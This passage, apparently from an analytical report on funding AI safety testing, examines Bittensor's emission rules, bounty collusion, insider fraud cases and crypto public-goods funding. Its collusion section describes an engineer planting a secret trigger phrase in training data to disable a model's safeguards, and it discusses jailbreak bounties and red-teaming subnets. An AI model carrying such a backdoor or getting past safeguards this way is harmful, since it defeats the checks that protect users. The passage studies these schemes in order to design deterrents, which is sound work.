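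TAO holders pay for this through dilution. About 10.85 million tokens were in circulation in April, and the network creates 1.3 million more a year, an increase of roughly 12%. (*Bittensor and TAO* gives a rate of about 5%, but that doesn't match its own figures.) Someone who owns 1% of all TAO and does nothing would own about 0.89% a year later. People who stake their tokens receive some of the new ones, so the loss falls mainly on holders of the roughly 30% of TAO that isn't staked.

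Dilution partly solves the free-rider problem, because holders can avoid contributing only by selling. But they accept dilution because they hope TAO's price will rise, not because they need the test results.

### How Bittensor decides which subnets to fund

A subnet's scoring rules determine which testers get paid, but the amount of money the subnet has depends on a separate rule, which Bittensor has changed repeatedly.

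| Period | What determined a subnet's share | What this encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Until February 2025 | Votes by the 64 largest validators | Winning over a few large holders |
| February to November 2025 | The price of the subnet's token | Pushing up the price |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | TAO staked minus TAO withdrawn | Attracting deposits and preventing sales |
| Since June 2026 | Average token price, with a penalty for withholding miners' pay | Raising the price while paying miners |

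The voting system depended on validators' judgement, and validators would have struggled to assess a growing number of subnets. Token prices were meant to bring in more opinions. kollab3's *Bittensor Ecosystem Deep Dive* describes how teams exploited this by organising a rise in their token's price, collecting a larger share of emission and then gradually selling.

Small subnets are particularly easy to manipulate. Their trading pools set the price as the amount of TAO divided by the amount of the subnet's token, and keep the product of the two amounts constant. Maymin found that the median pool among small subnets held about 540 TAO. If someone buys the subnet's token with 54 TAO, the price changes by:

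(594 ÷ 540)² − 1 = 21%

At $232 per TAO, that purchase costs about $12,500. If nobody else trades, the buyer can later sell the tokens and recover nearly all the money. The buyer wouldn't have to improve the subnet's work, but would have to hold the tokens for a while because the rule uses an average price over time, and other people might sell in the meantime.

The November 2025 rule based rewards on staking instead. A subnet where people withdrew more TAO than they deposited would receive nothing. According to TAO Times' *Proposed Emissions Changes*, the aim was to reward subnets that held on to TAO and cut off idle ones. Staking was supposed to be harder to fake because a team had to put real money at risk.

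It also gave owners a reason to stop paying miners, who on a testing subnet are the testers. Miners often sell their tokens to cover their costs, and those sales reduced the subnet's funding. An owner could therefore increase that funding by destroying the miners' reward before they received it. According to Gaspar, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the reward by 16 April 2026, and only 20 were paying it in full.

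Owners found another way to profit. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* explains that someone with several subnets could put money into one, collect the extra emission, withdraw the money and move it to the next. By the time they returned to the first subnet, the withdrawal no longer had much effect on the average.

In June 2026, Bittensor went back to using prices but added a penalty:

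subnet's weight = average token price × (1 − share of miners' pay withheld)

Suppose three subnets have the same token price. One pays its miners in full, one withholds half and one withholds 99%. They receive about 66%, 33% and 1% of the money. This penalty for withholding is a clear improvement for miners, but it only covers pay that goes to an account belonging to the owner. An owner might avoid it by secretly running a miner under another name.

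Bittensor has also tried to remove unused subnets. *Bittensor Cleans House* describes a weekly review that stopped emission to more than 50 subnets, many of which had no working code or paid no miners. In July 2026, Bittensor introduced a threshold around the 32nd-ranked subnet to direct more money towards subnets with higher prices. It acknowledged in *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) that under the previous rule "a subnet nobody uses still collects a slice of every block".

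Concentrating money in the leading subnets may reduce waste, but it could hurt useful testing that investors find dull. A subnet that carefully repeated last month's safety tests would have to compete for investors with subnets that promise a major new AI model.

### Does speculation crowd out quality?

Speculation needn't be harmful if investors can tell which subnets do good work. Gaspar mentions the argument that investors who can assess thousands of public companies should be able to assess 128 subnets. But most subnet tokens attract very little trading. Only nine had more than 1,000 traders in the week to 1 May 2026, and in over a third of subnets the 20 largest holders accounted for most of the volume.

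Maymin studied these tokens' returns from February 2025 to March 2026. Tokens of the smallest third of subnets returned an average of 1.01 percentage points more per day than those of the largest third. Maymin attributes much of this gap to pool size, because the same amount of new TAO moves the price more in a small pool. When Bittensor halved emission, the gap fell from 1.17 to 0.51 points, close to the halving expected from this effect. Tokens that had recently risen also tended to keep rising.

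Both patterns could arise without anyone knowing whether a subnet's work is good. But the study didn't measure quality, so it can't show that investors ignored quality. The halving also came soon after the change to the staking rule, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The gains were mostly theoretical, since trading costs would have eliminated them for anyone investing $100,000. Maymin discloses owning part of a Bittensor project.

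The destruction of miners' rewards is stronger evidence that speculation can crowd out quality. The funding rule was based on investors' behaviour, and owners responded by cutting the pay of the people doing the work. Some may have had other reasons, such as having no useful work for miners yet, but the rule clearly gave them an incentive to do it.

Targon, however, evidently offered a service that a customer wanted despite speculation in its token. Dippy AI, a company with 8.6 million users, moved all its computing to Targon, according to *Bittensor and TAO*, even though it could have used an ordinary provider. Customers can quickly tell whether a computing service works, though. They may not find out for years that safety testers missed something, so testing subnets can't rely on them as easily to expose poor work.

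### Recall's skill markets

Recall, another crypto project, lets people choose which AI abilities get tested by staking its token, RECALL, on a skill such as fixing JavaScript code. The money funds contests between AI systems. Stakers can earn a return if they support strong performers early and can lose money if they choose badly. This account comes from USV, a venture capital firm that has invested in Recall, which described the system when the token launched.

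Recall's design gives a clearer signal than Bittensor's. A rise in the price of a Bittensor subnet might reflect its product, its emission or a rumour. A stake on JavaScript debugging at least shows which skill somebody wants tested. It doesn't show that there is a customer, though, because the staker may only expect other people to stake later.

Recall's early figures come from a cryptocurrency trading contest. In the first week, more than 100 agents made over 100,000 trades worth $1.2 million in total, but none of that money was payment for evaluation. Trading profits are easy to measure, but a week of profits is weak evidence of skill, since some of 100 agents would do well by luck. Assessing skills such as giving safe medical advice would require expert judges, and Recall would have to find the money to pay them.

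### Is emission start-up capital?

Bittensor's defenders compare emission to investment in young companies, which often lose money for years while they build a product and find customers. Gaspar notes that venture-backed AI companies also receive large subsidies, and that one very successful subnet could justify the cost of the others. High rewards may attract skilled people from around the world who would never get a job at a leading AI developer.

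The network has produced some real results. Reading Football Club uses one subnet's software to analyse matches, according to The Block, which cites an annual report by Yuma, a company set up to promote Bittensor. Miners on another subnet, Templar, trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on more than 70 separate machines or groups of machines. The model performed about as well as a leading open model from 2023, which is impressive for a loosely organised group.

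However, an investor in a company owns part of it. kollab3 points out that subnet tokens carry no formal claim on revenue. Some subnets, including the largest, Chutes, choose to use their revenue to buy back their tokens, but others don't have to.

Covenant, the company that ran Templar and two other subnets, left Bittensor in April 2026 and sold its tokens. TAO's price fell 24% within hours, which reduced the dollar value of every other subnet's rewards. Bittensor had helped pay for Covenant's work but had no share in what the company did next. Covenant accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having too much control, including over its emission, and Steeves denied having sole control.

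Subsidies can also make demand look stronger than it is. *Bittensor and TAO* estimates that Chutes, which sold access to AI models, received about $52 million a year in token emissions and earned between $1.3 million and $2.4 million from customers. It charged 85% less than some competitors. Without the subsidy, it might have had to charge 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as they did, and nobody knows how many customers would stay at that price.

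If emission is start-up capital, outside revenue should grow quickly enough to replace it. Bittensor expects to halve emission again around December 2029, which would leave it worth about $152 million a year at a TAO price of $232. To match that by then, outside revenue would have to grow by about 90% a year from the top estimate of $15 million, or almost triple every year from the bottom estimate of $3 million. Successful start-ups sometimes grow that fast, as Arena did, so the defenders' case isn't absurd. It would be much easier to assess if subnets published audited accounts that separated customers' payments from token sales, registration fees and purchases by their own investors.

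To show that tokens can pay for testing, a subnet such as Trishool or Perturb would need customers who paid the full cost in ordinary money and came back when a new model was released. Revenue from computing wouldn't show this. The subnet's miners would also need to find flaws that cheaper automated tests had missed. An outside laboratory could check this fairly cheaply with a blind comparison, by planting known flaws in several models and recording how many the subnet found and what it paid for each one.

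## When do attackers and defenders gain by colluding?

People who attack an AI system can collude with people who build, defend or judge it in two ways. One is to plant a flaw, as an engineer might do so that a friend can find it and claim a reward. A laboratory might also plant flaws for a legitimate reason, to check how good the testers are. The other way to collude is to agree to hide a real flaw from everyone else. Flaws planted for rewards mostly waste a sponsor's money, while hidden ones can leave the public exposed to a danger that somebody has already found.

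### When planting a flaw pays

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer slips examples into the training data so that a secret phrase switches off a model's safeguards. An outside accomplice "discovers" the phrase, claims the reward and shares it with the engineer. If B is the reward, c the cost of the scheme, p the chance that someone catches the pair and F the penalty, they can expect:

gain = B − c − pF

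Collusion between an attacker and a defender stops being profitable when the chance of detection, p, is greater than (B − c) ÷ F, where B is the bounty, c is the cost of the scheme and F is the penalty if they are caught. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. If the scheme costs $5,000 and the penalty is $100,000, the sponsor has to catch more than 45% of colluding pairs to deter them. With a 20% chance of detection, a pair would make $25,000 on average.

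The penalty for collusion includes lost careers as well as fines. If the pair would lose $1 million in future earnings, a detection rate of 4.5% is enough to make collusion unprofitable on average. A well-paid engineer would therefore be foolish to collude for one bounty, though an anonymous accomplice abroad may have much less to lose.

The engineer could avoid the cost of planting a weakness by telling the accomplice about one that colleagues have already found but not fixed. With no costs, the required detection rate rises to 50%, and the actual chance of detection probably falls because the model contains no trace of tampering.

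### Whose money it is

A company that funds its own bounty can't profit by planting flaws, because it would pay out $50,000, get back at most $50,000 and lose the $5,000 it spent on the scheme. Its employees can profit, because their employer pays the reward.

Attackers and defenders can gain by colluding when an outsider pays the reward, because they can split it. The Internet Bug Bounty, now paused, was funded by outsiders. Ellis and Bollampalli note in *Bug Bounties and FOSS* that the open-source projects paid nothing towards the rewards. HackerOne invited its customers to contribute 1% to 10% of what they already spent on bounties. If a fund like this offered $50,000, a project's maintainer and a friend could plan a flaw together and share the $45,000 left after $5,000 in costs.

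The maintainer might not need the friend to profit from a planted flaw. Under the fund's 80/20 split, the project would receive $10,000 when an honest researcher found the flaw, or $5,000 after costs. There would be no accomplice to confess, but with the same $100,000 penalty, a 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter the maintainer. HackerOne had a good reason for the split, since volunteers were doing the repairs. Most maintainers would also have far more than $5,000 of reputation to lose.

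Token emission also brings in outside money, and no single token holder has much reason to watch how it is spent. Someone who owns 1% of a network's tokens loses roughly $500 to a fraudulent $50,000 reward, which wouldn't pay for an investigation. On Bittensor, the other miners in the subnet lose more because they share a pool of rewards with the cheat. They have a strong reason to complain but may not be able to see how validators reached their scores.

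### What insiders have done

The cases below come from ordinary software and computer security, and none involves an AI bounty or a token network. The closest case in the networks described earlier is Capcomp, where two validators submitted identical scores, but copying explains that at least as well as collusion does. The lack of cases from AI bounties and token networks isn't strong evidence that participants are honest, because AI bounties are new and confidentiality agreements cover much of what happens in them.

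In 2022 HackerOne accused one of its employees of taking customers' confidential vulnerability reports and resubmitting them for money. The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers, according to The Stack (2022). The Hacker News (2022) reports that the employee used a false account to collect bounties for a handful of the reports. The flaws were real, and the same person acted as both finder and insider.

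Duplicate reports are common because researchers often find the same flaw separately. A HackerOne employee's scheme to claim other people's bounties came to light when a customer complained on 22 June about an aggressive message. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people's bounties* (2022) describes how HackerOne checked its access logs, then linked a false account to the employee by tracing the payments. The employee called the claims "baseless". If HackerOne is right, the scheme might have lasted much longer had the message been polite.

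David Tinley, a contractor at Siemens, hid code in programs he had written for the company so that they would fail after a certain date, and Siemens called him in to repair them. He did this from about 2014 until May 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). SecurityWeek reports that Siemens paid him for the repairs. A court sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him $7,500.

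Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at another technology company, tried to get much more. He stole his employer's data in December 2020 and joined the team responding to the theft. Posing as an outside attacker, he then demanded 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed "backdoor". The company refused to pay, and he was sentenced to six years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*.

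Tinley and Sharp each worked alone, but Angelo Martino colluded with the other side. He negotiated on behalf of victims with ransomware gangs, which lock up companies' data and demand payment. One gang paid him to reveal how much his clients were prepared to pay. CyberScoop reports that he passed on their insurance limits and that five victims paid a total of $75.3 million. In July 2026 a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison, and investigators have seized $10 million of his assets (the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*).

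The people who check reports for an AI bounty hold similar secrets. They know which weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed and how little evidence it takes to get a claim accepted. Nobody can estimate the chance of detection from these four cases, because they include only schemes that were detected.

### Paying for silence

In October 2016, hackers stole the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers from the ride-hailing company Uber, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025). Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme. In return, they promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research.

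The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, was already investigating a similar 2014 break-in at Uber, and Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the commission. Nobody told the commission about the new break-in, and Sullivan approved further statements that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although some of the stolen data was not. The secret lasted more than a year, until a new chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

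A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a serious crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no crime to conceal. In *USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) rejected this argument because the law requires permission at the moment of access. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

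The ruling protects honest testers as well. McKeown pointed out that if companies could change permission afterwards, hackers could steal data and demand retroactive permission along with the ransom. A company could also retroactively withdraw permission from a researcher who had followed its rules. The court left open whether a bounty's rules can authorise access in advance, which is the question testers most need answered.

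An ordinary confidentiality agreement is not a cover-up. OpenAI's biology terms also bind testers to secrecy, but the terms are public and testers accept them before starting. Uber wrote its agreement after the break-in, left out the fact that the hackers had downloaded data, and kept the agreement from a regulator that was asking about the subject.

The incentive to buy silence can be far larger than the incentive to plant a flaw. Suppose a developer would lose $1 million in sales if a tester published a finding, and the tester values the credit for publishing it at $20,000. Any payment between those two figures leaves both better off, and neither has to consider the harm to users.

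Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the secret comes out anyway, in which case the developer loses the sales and pays a penalty P. The deal stops being worthwhile when:

0.8 × $1,000,000 − 0.2 × P = $20,000, so P = $3.9 million

The necessary penalty may be somewhat smaller in practice, because customers tend to punish a cover-up more than a flaw. But the penalty grows with the developer's sales, whereas the profit from planting a flaw can't exceed the reward.

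A developer that pays its own bounty therefore has no reason to plant flaws, but it can use the bounty to buy silence. An outside fund attracts people who plant flaws, but it has no reason to keep real ones quiet, and it can raise the price of silence. If a fund pays $50,000 for a published finding, the developer must offer more than $70,000 to suppress it, which is still a small sum for a company with $1 million at stake.

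### Making collusion harder

Before announcing a contest, a sponsor can freeze the model by recording a digital fingerprint of the model and its filters that would reveal any later change. Nobody can then plant a flaw in response to the reward. Freezing works less well for a permanent bounty, because engineers know their next model will be eligible. It also doesn't stop them from tipping off a friend. Testers spend their time on a version that customers may soon stop using, and somebody has to pay to keep that version running.

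Delayed payment makes planting riskier. In the original example, the pair keep the $50,000 even if the sponsor later catches them. If the sponsor holds the money until it has investigated, they lose the reward as well:

gain = (1 − p)B − c − pF

| When the sponsor pays | Detection rate needed to deter the pair |
|---|---|
| All of it when it accepts the claim | 45% |
| A fifth at once, the rest after an investigation | 32% |
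| All of it after an investigation | 30% |

Paying a fifth immediately keeps nearly all of the benefit of delaying payment and gives honest testers some income while they wait. The delay also allows more time for evidence to emerge.

The Internet Bug Bounty went further, paying only after the project had fixed the flaw and published a notice that credited the finder. That made it hard to use the fund's money to buy silence, but the finder had to wait for volunteers who might be slow. An AI developer might never fully fix a jailbreak, so an AI bounty would need a deadline instead. If an independent party held the money during the delay, the sponsor couldn't use an investigation as an excuse to keep it.

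Using several independent graders makes it harder to get a false claim accepted through bribery, but it is expensive. In the earlier example of specialist checking, each check cost $1,000 and 5% of claims were valid. With 100 claims, three graders for every claim would cost $300,000, or $60,000 per valid finding. Using one grader at first and adding two more only for the five claims that the sponsor is about to pay would cost $110,000, or $22,000 per valid finding.

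The cheaper method would miss a grader who deliberately rejects claims of real flaws, because nobody rechecks rejected claims. An honest tester would appeal, but one bribed to keep quiet would not. Rechecking ten of the 95 rejections would cost another $10,000 and give the sponsor about an 11% chance of catching any particular false rejection.

The sponsor can test graders by secretly mixing in control reports that it already knows to be valid or worthless. This quickly exposes someone who approves everything without looking. It is less effective against a corrupt grader, who can judge the controls honestly and cheat only for a friend. Removing names from reports helps, but the friend could mark a report with an agreed phrase. Controls also take up graders' time, so adding ten controls to 100 specialist claims would cost another $10,000, plus the cost of inventing them.

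None of these measures stops a developer from paying a tester privately. A law could at least make it illegal to hide what the tester found, by requiring developers to disclose each serious finding by a fixed date, along with the version affected and any money paid to the finder. For a biological jailbreak, the public notice could leave out the method, and a government body could hold the details. Developers would lose some sales and attackers would learn roughly where to look, so the deadline has to leave time for a repair.

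Uber's case shows the limits of this remedy. The company already had a legal duty to answer the regulator's questions, but it kept the break-in secret until it had a new chief executive. A disclosure law works better if testers can report a flaw to the authorities without breaking their contracts.

### Miners and validators

On a token network, a miner and a validator who collude can redirect everyone else's rewards. Two proposed Bittensor subnets include measures meant to prevent this.

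ARES would pay miners for AI agents that withstand attacks. Its validators would both invent the attacks and grade the results, and they would earn more for attacks that do more damage. The initial plan gives miners 70% of the reward and validators 30%. JacobKohav describes the design in detail in *ARES Subnet* but has not released working software.

The double role creates a temptation to collude. A validator could warn one miner about a coming attack. That miner's agent would survive while its rivals failed, and the damage to the rivals would make the attack look impressive, so the miner and the validator would both earn more.

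To counter collusion, ARES assigns validators at random, hides the attacks, has validators audit one another and uses the median of their scores, which a single extreme score can't move far. The table shows how often a colluding group would hold a majority of a randomly chosen panel, which would let it set the median.

| Colluding validators | Panel of three | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 20% | 4% |
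| 12 of 20 | 66% | 80% |

Larger panels help if most validators are honest but make matters worse if most are not. Random selection also depends on the 20 validators being 20 different people. ARES requires validators to lock up tokens before proposing an attack, which makes extra identities more expensive but doesn't prevent a rich participant from buying several. The median protects the scores but doesn't prevent leaks, because a validator can grade everyone accurately and still profit from leaking an attack.

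RedNet works the other way round, with miners attacking AI models and validators grading the attacks. In each round of about an hour, a miner puts down a deposit to discourage spam and may submit up to 20 prompts. Validators run each prompt five times, then score it for reliability, severity and novelty. According to its *How It Works*, RedNet compares each attack with every earlier one in its collection, so near-copies earn almost nothing.

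That rule would make the theft alleged at HackerOne much harder. Submissions close before grading starts, so if a validator passes a good attack to a friend, the friend can't submit it in that round. By the next round, the attack is already in the collection, unless the thieves had enough voting power to reject the original.

The workload is a bigger weakness. If 200 miners each submitted 20 prompts, every validator would have to run 20,000 tests in the roughly ten minutes set aside for grading. Validators who miss the deadline lose half their influence for the round, so anyone who fell behind would be tempted to copy another validator's scores. The copied scores would look like agreement among independent graders.

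Honest grading is not a dominant strategy for validators, although RedNet calls it "the dominant rational strategy". A dominant strategy pays best whatever everyone else does. Bittensor pays validators less when they disagree with the majority of the stake, so an honest validator loses money if that majority is colluding. ARES has a similar problem because a validator's score depends partly on agreement with other validators.

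RedNet also has all validators grade a tenth of the submissions again and flags those who stray from the consensus. This can catch a validator who cheats alone, but not a colluding majority, because the majority sets the consensus. Control cases with known answers would be a better check because they compare validators' grades with the truth instead of with each other, but neither design includes them. Someone would have to write the cases, pay for them and keep the answers secret, and that person couldn't safely be a miner, a validator or the owner of the subnet.

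## What is the track record of crypto-funded public goods?

Since 2019, cryptocurrency projects have paid for public goods, mostly open-source software that many of the projects rely on. Programmes connected to Ethereum, the network where most of this funding took place, have given out over $150 million, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues. Most of this money went to projects chosen by donors, voters or jurors, unlike Bittensor's token emission.

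### How quadratic funding works

In quadratic funding, a sponsor adds money to people's donations and gives the most to projects with many donors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed the method with two co-authors in 2018. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

amount received = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one donor's contribution. The sponsor pays the difference between this amount and the donations, which is the match.

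| Donations | Amount received | Match |
|---|---|---|
| One of $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Four of $25 | $400 | $300 |
| One hundred of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The formula discourages free-riding. If the ten organisations that would each gain $20,000 from a $100,000 test of an AI model donate $1,000 each, the evaluator receives (10 × √1,000)² = $100,000 and can run the test. If one of them keeps its $1,000, the evaluator receives only $81,000 and can't. An organisation that withheld its donation would therefore risk a $20,000 benefit to save $1,000.

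The sponsor, however, has to pay $90,000 of the $100,000. Sponsors usually can't promise that much to every project, so they set up a fixed matching pool and scale all the matches down to fit. If the pool covered a tenth of the full matches, the evaluator would get $10,000 from the donors and $9,000 from the sponsor.

### Fake donors and colluding ones

Quadratic funding is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Someone with $100 can open 100 accounts and donate $1 from each to their own project. Before any cap, the project receives $9,900 in matching funds, and the attacker gets the original $100 back.

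When the pool is fixed, any money that goes to a fake project is taken from honest ones. Suppose the pool is $5,000 and the only project has 100 real donors who gave $1 each. That project would receive the whole pool. If a cheat adds a fake project with 100 fake donors, also giving $1 each, each project gets $2,500.

Gitcoin, the organisation that ran the best-known rounds, has tried several defences, including a cap on each project's share of the pool and Gitcoin Passport, which donors use to collect evidence that they are real people. Gitcoin says donors in its latest round needed either a Passport score above 50 or more than 15 pieces of evidence.

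Passport doesn't stop real people from colluding. A project could spend $600 paying 100 people $6 each to donate $1 to it, and bring in up to $10,000.

Gitcoin therefore also uses cluster matching, which reduces the match when a project's donors have similar patterns of giving. In the extreme case, the formula would count 100 such donors as one person who gave $100, and the project would get no match. But genuine communities also give to the same projects. In a reply to Owocki's *gtc retrospective* (2026), a fundraiser for developers on a rival network wrote that the matching formula had not recognised their supporters, because few of them were regular Ethereum users.

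A fourth defence is encrypted voting, which stops voters from proving how they voted, so a briber can't check whether a bribe worked. dwddao and colleagues consider it too awkward to use for very large rounds.

### Gitcoin's record

Gitcoin held its first quadratic funding round in February 2019, with a $25,000 matching pool and 200 donors. Projects received $38,000 in all, according to Kevin Owocki, Gitcoin's founder.

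The programme grew quickly during the cryptocurrency boom. *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a history that an AI model compiled from Gitcoin's forum, puts the peak at $6.1 million for about 1,800 projects in December 2021. That round was the first to cap each project at 2.5% of the matching pool, after one project had taken about 65% of one category in the previous round.

Fraud grew too. In June 2022 Gitcoin's investigators classed 16,000 of 44,000 contributors as Sybils and estimated that catching them had saved $879,000. Outsiders couldn't inspect the investigators' methods. By late 2023 Gitcoin had replaced those methods with Passport and public matching rules.

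Gitcoin's own totals are inconsistent. Owocki gives $72 million for the first 15 rounds, while Gitcoin's *Evolving Together* gives $60 million for the first 20. Both are far larger than the AI prizes and bounties described earlier.

The more recent rounds were much smaller. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from the *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, written by Giveth, the donation platform that ran the quadratic part of the latest round.

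| Round | Matching pool | Donations | Donors | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG22, late 2024 | $1,518,000 | $294,972 | 28,190 | 496 |
| GG23, April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 | 235 |
| GG24, October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | 64 |

The 95% fall in the number of donors in a year overstates the decline, because the GG24 row covers only two quadratic rounds for a short list of software projects. Donations per project hardly changed between GG22 and GG24, from about $595 to $573, and the average match rose from roughly $3,060 to $4,690. GG24 also gave out money by other methods, and had about $1.8 million available in total, including $632,500 from outside partners (Gitcoin, *GG24 Domains and Allocations*).

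The fall in Gitcoin's own resources is clearer. It once spent $1.2 million a month, and Owocki now questions what that money achieved. In May 2025 it closed the unit that made its grant software, because the unit had been spending more than it earned for some time (Gitcoin, 2025). By 23 July 2026 it had $6.9 million in its treasury and $10.2 million in its matching pool, according to its budget request (Gitcoin, 2026). Owocki puts the total at over $20 million in December 2025, though he may have counted different accounts.

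Gitcoin has also stopped funding software through its Gitcoin Grants programme. In *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (2026), MathildaDV, its head of operations, announced a replacement focused on defensive technology. Within months Gitcoin changed direction again, and it is now building an app to help people find local shops and events. It plans to spend the matching pool on local projects and hopes the new strategy will attract $30 million from philanthropists.

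### Optimism's rewards for past work

Retroactive funding pays people for useful work they have already done. Its supporters argue that voters can agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. Funders don't have to guess which applicants will deliver, but applicants have to find the money to do the work first.

Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum itself, ran the largest programme of this kind. *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, 2026) reports that it set aside 850 million of its OP tokens, a fifth of the total supply. Voters called badgeholders divided the money, and each had one vote regardless of how many tokens they owned.

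The sums in the table come from Gitcoin's *Impact Measurement in Retroactive Funding* (2024). The description of the voting comes from *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* by Open Source Observer (OSO), which supplied data for the programme.

| Round | Tokens | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (January 2024) | 30 million OP | Set an amount for each of more than 600 projects |
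| 4 (June 2024) | 10 million OP | Chose which measures of usage should count |
| 5 (autumn 2024) | 8 million OP | Judged 20 to 30 projects each, grouped by expertise |
| 6 (late 2024) | 2.4 million OP | Judged work on Optimism's governance |

*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) values four completed rounds at over $100 million. How much recipients earned depended on when they sold their OP tokens. In Round 3, each ten-cent change in the price of OP changed the total value of the awards by $3 million.

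Round 3 funded 501 projects, but voters felt overwhelmed. A project needed at least 17 votes to receive funding, so projects near that threshold campaigned for support. Voters struggled to tell weak projects from good ones that few people had heard of. OSO concluded that very large rounds turn into popularity contests.

### Voting on measurements instead of projects

In Round 4, voters chose measures of usage, and a formula applied their choices to more than 200 projects. The voters found this much easier and generally thought the top projects got a fair reward. But the measures missed qualities such as originality and worked badly for some of the newest kinds of software.

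Round 5 went back to judging projects, this time with experts. Experts and non-experts made very different choices, and about 80% of the badgeholders who answered a survey preferred the experts' choices. But the rewards were too even, because many voters gave a little to every project and the round used the median vote.

A median protects against cheating but ignores strong opinions. Suppose five voters want to give a project 0%, 1%, 2%, 12% and 15% of the money. The median is 2%, although the average is 6%. If the highest voter is a friend of the project and raises their vote from 15% to 50%, the median stays at 2%. But if the two highest voters are experts who know that the project is exceptional, they can't raise the median by voting higher either.

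Large projects could get around this by splitting up. In a discussion of the results, OSO's Carl Cervone estimated from memory that a large project might receive 3% to 5% and a small one 1% to 2%. The large project could therefore present itself as five small ones and collect 5% to 10%.

Briman and colleagues also found serious weaknesses in Optimism's voting rules. They recommend a system that adds artificial votes before taking the medians, and adjusts those votes until the projects' shares add up to 100%. This system would give voters nothing to gain by exaggerating, but it wouldn't help voters who don't know which projects are good.

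In 2025 Optimism moved further towards measurement by having voters choose between three formulas for rewarding applications on its network, as cerv1.eth explains in *Retro Funding S7*. The formulas all used the money held in each application, its transactions, its fees and its monthly users, but they treated change over time differently. An application that grew from 100 users to 150, for example, would score 150 for adoption, 50 for growth and 100 for retention. The winning formula gave extra weight to retention and received 53 approvals, against 36 and 16 for the others.

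Allocating funds by formula saves voters' time and rewards steady use, but a project can inflate its transaction count by trading with itself. The formulas also depend on data that most kinds of public goods don't produce.

After five rounds, OSO said it didn't yet have the data to show that retroactive funding led to better results than other methods. That is disappointing for a programme of this size, though conventional grant-makers often can't show that their methods work better either.

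In January 2026 Optimism paused the programme for at least 12 months and said it would propose other uses for some or all of the roughly 775 million OP still in reserve, according to the Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* (2026). It wanted to concentrate on its own software and on business customers. In June it also suspended the voting body the badgeholders belonged to, citing low and falling participation (Optimism Foundation's *Governance Update #12*). By then it had spent less than a tenth of the tokens it had set aside.

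Other networks copied the idea. According to Owocki, Filecoin gave 1,055,000 of its tokens to nearly 200 projects over three rounds, and Celo gave 250,000 of its tokens to 89 projects. In Filecoin's second round, 92% of the money went to applicants who had taken part before. Those applicants may have deserved the money, but voters may also have rewarded names they recognised.

### Deep Funding and its jury

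Deep Funding, which divides grants using the prediction market described earlier, depends on a jury of experts. Jurors compare pairs of software projects and say which has been more valuable to Ethereum, and by how much. The market forecasts their conclusions, and those forecasts determine each project's share of the money.

A project also passes on some of its share to the software it depends on. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives the example of a project with a 10% share of a $350,000 fund, or $35,000. If the market put the project's originality at 80%, it would keep $28,000 and the other $7,000 would go to its dependencies.

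In a trial in late 2025, jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects, and traders put more than $10,000 behind their forecasts. The organisers gave ten traders money to trade with. Five of them made a profit and three made small losses. The organisers took this as a good sign, but a few traders' profits don't prove that the jury was right.

The first full round had $350,000 to divide among 98 projects and their dependencies. When the organisers reported on its progress, traders had traded only $1,500. A project that could push its share from 1% to 2% would gain $3,500, more than twice the total traded. The organisers argue that other traders would profit by correcting the price, but this is true only if enough of them are paying attention. The organisers planned to finish the round after Gitcoin's next round, GG25, but Gitcoin has since ended the grants programme.

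The jury is a bigger concern. kronosapiens (2025) analysed 611 judgments by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of Ethereum's core projects, they chose the same winner 63% of the time. For more varied projects, they agreed 89% of the time.

Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so 63% is not very impressive. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each juror independently finds it with probability p. Then:

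chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 63% implies that each juror is right about 75% of the time, and 89% implies about 94%. If three jurors judged each pair of core projects, the majority would be right about 85% of the time, at three times the cost. These are rough estimates because the 63% comes from only 60 pairs and the 89% from 28. Jurors may also disagree because they value different things, in which case there is no right answer.

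Jurors were worse at judging how much better one project was than another. Allan Niemerg, who built a new tool for the jury, found that the typical juror rated the project they preferred five times as valuable as the other, but the judgments taken together fitted a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as another project. When Niemerg reconciled that rating with the other judgments, Solidity received about a quarter of all the money. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg notes that the juror had no way of seeing this effect.

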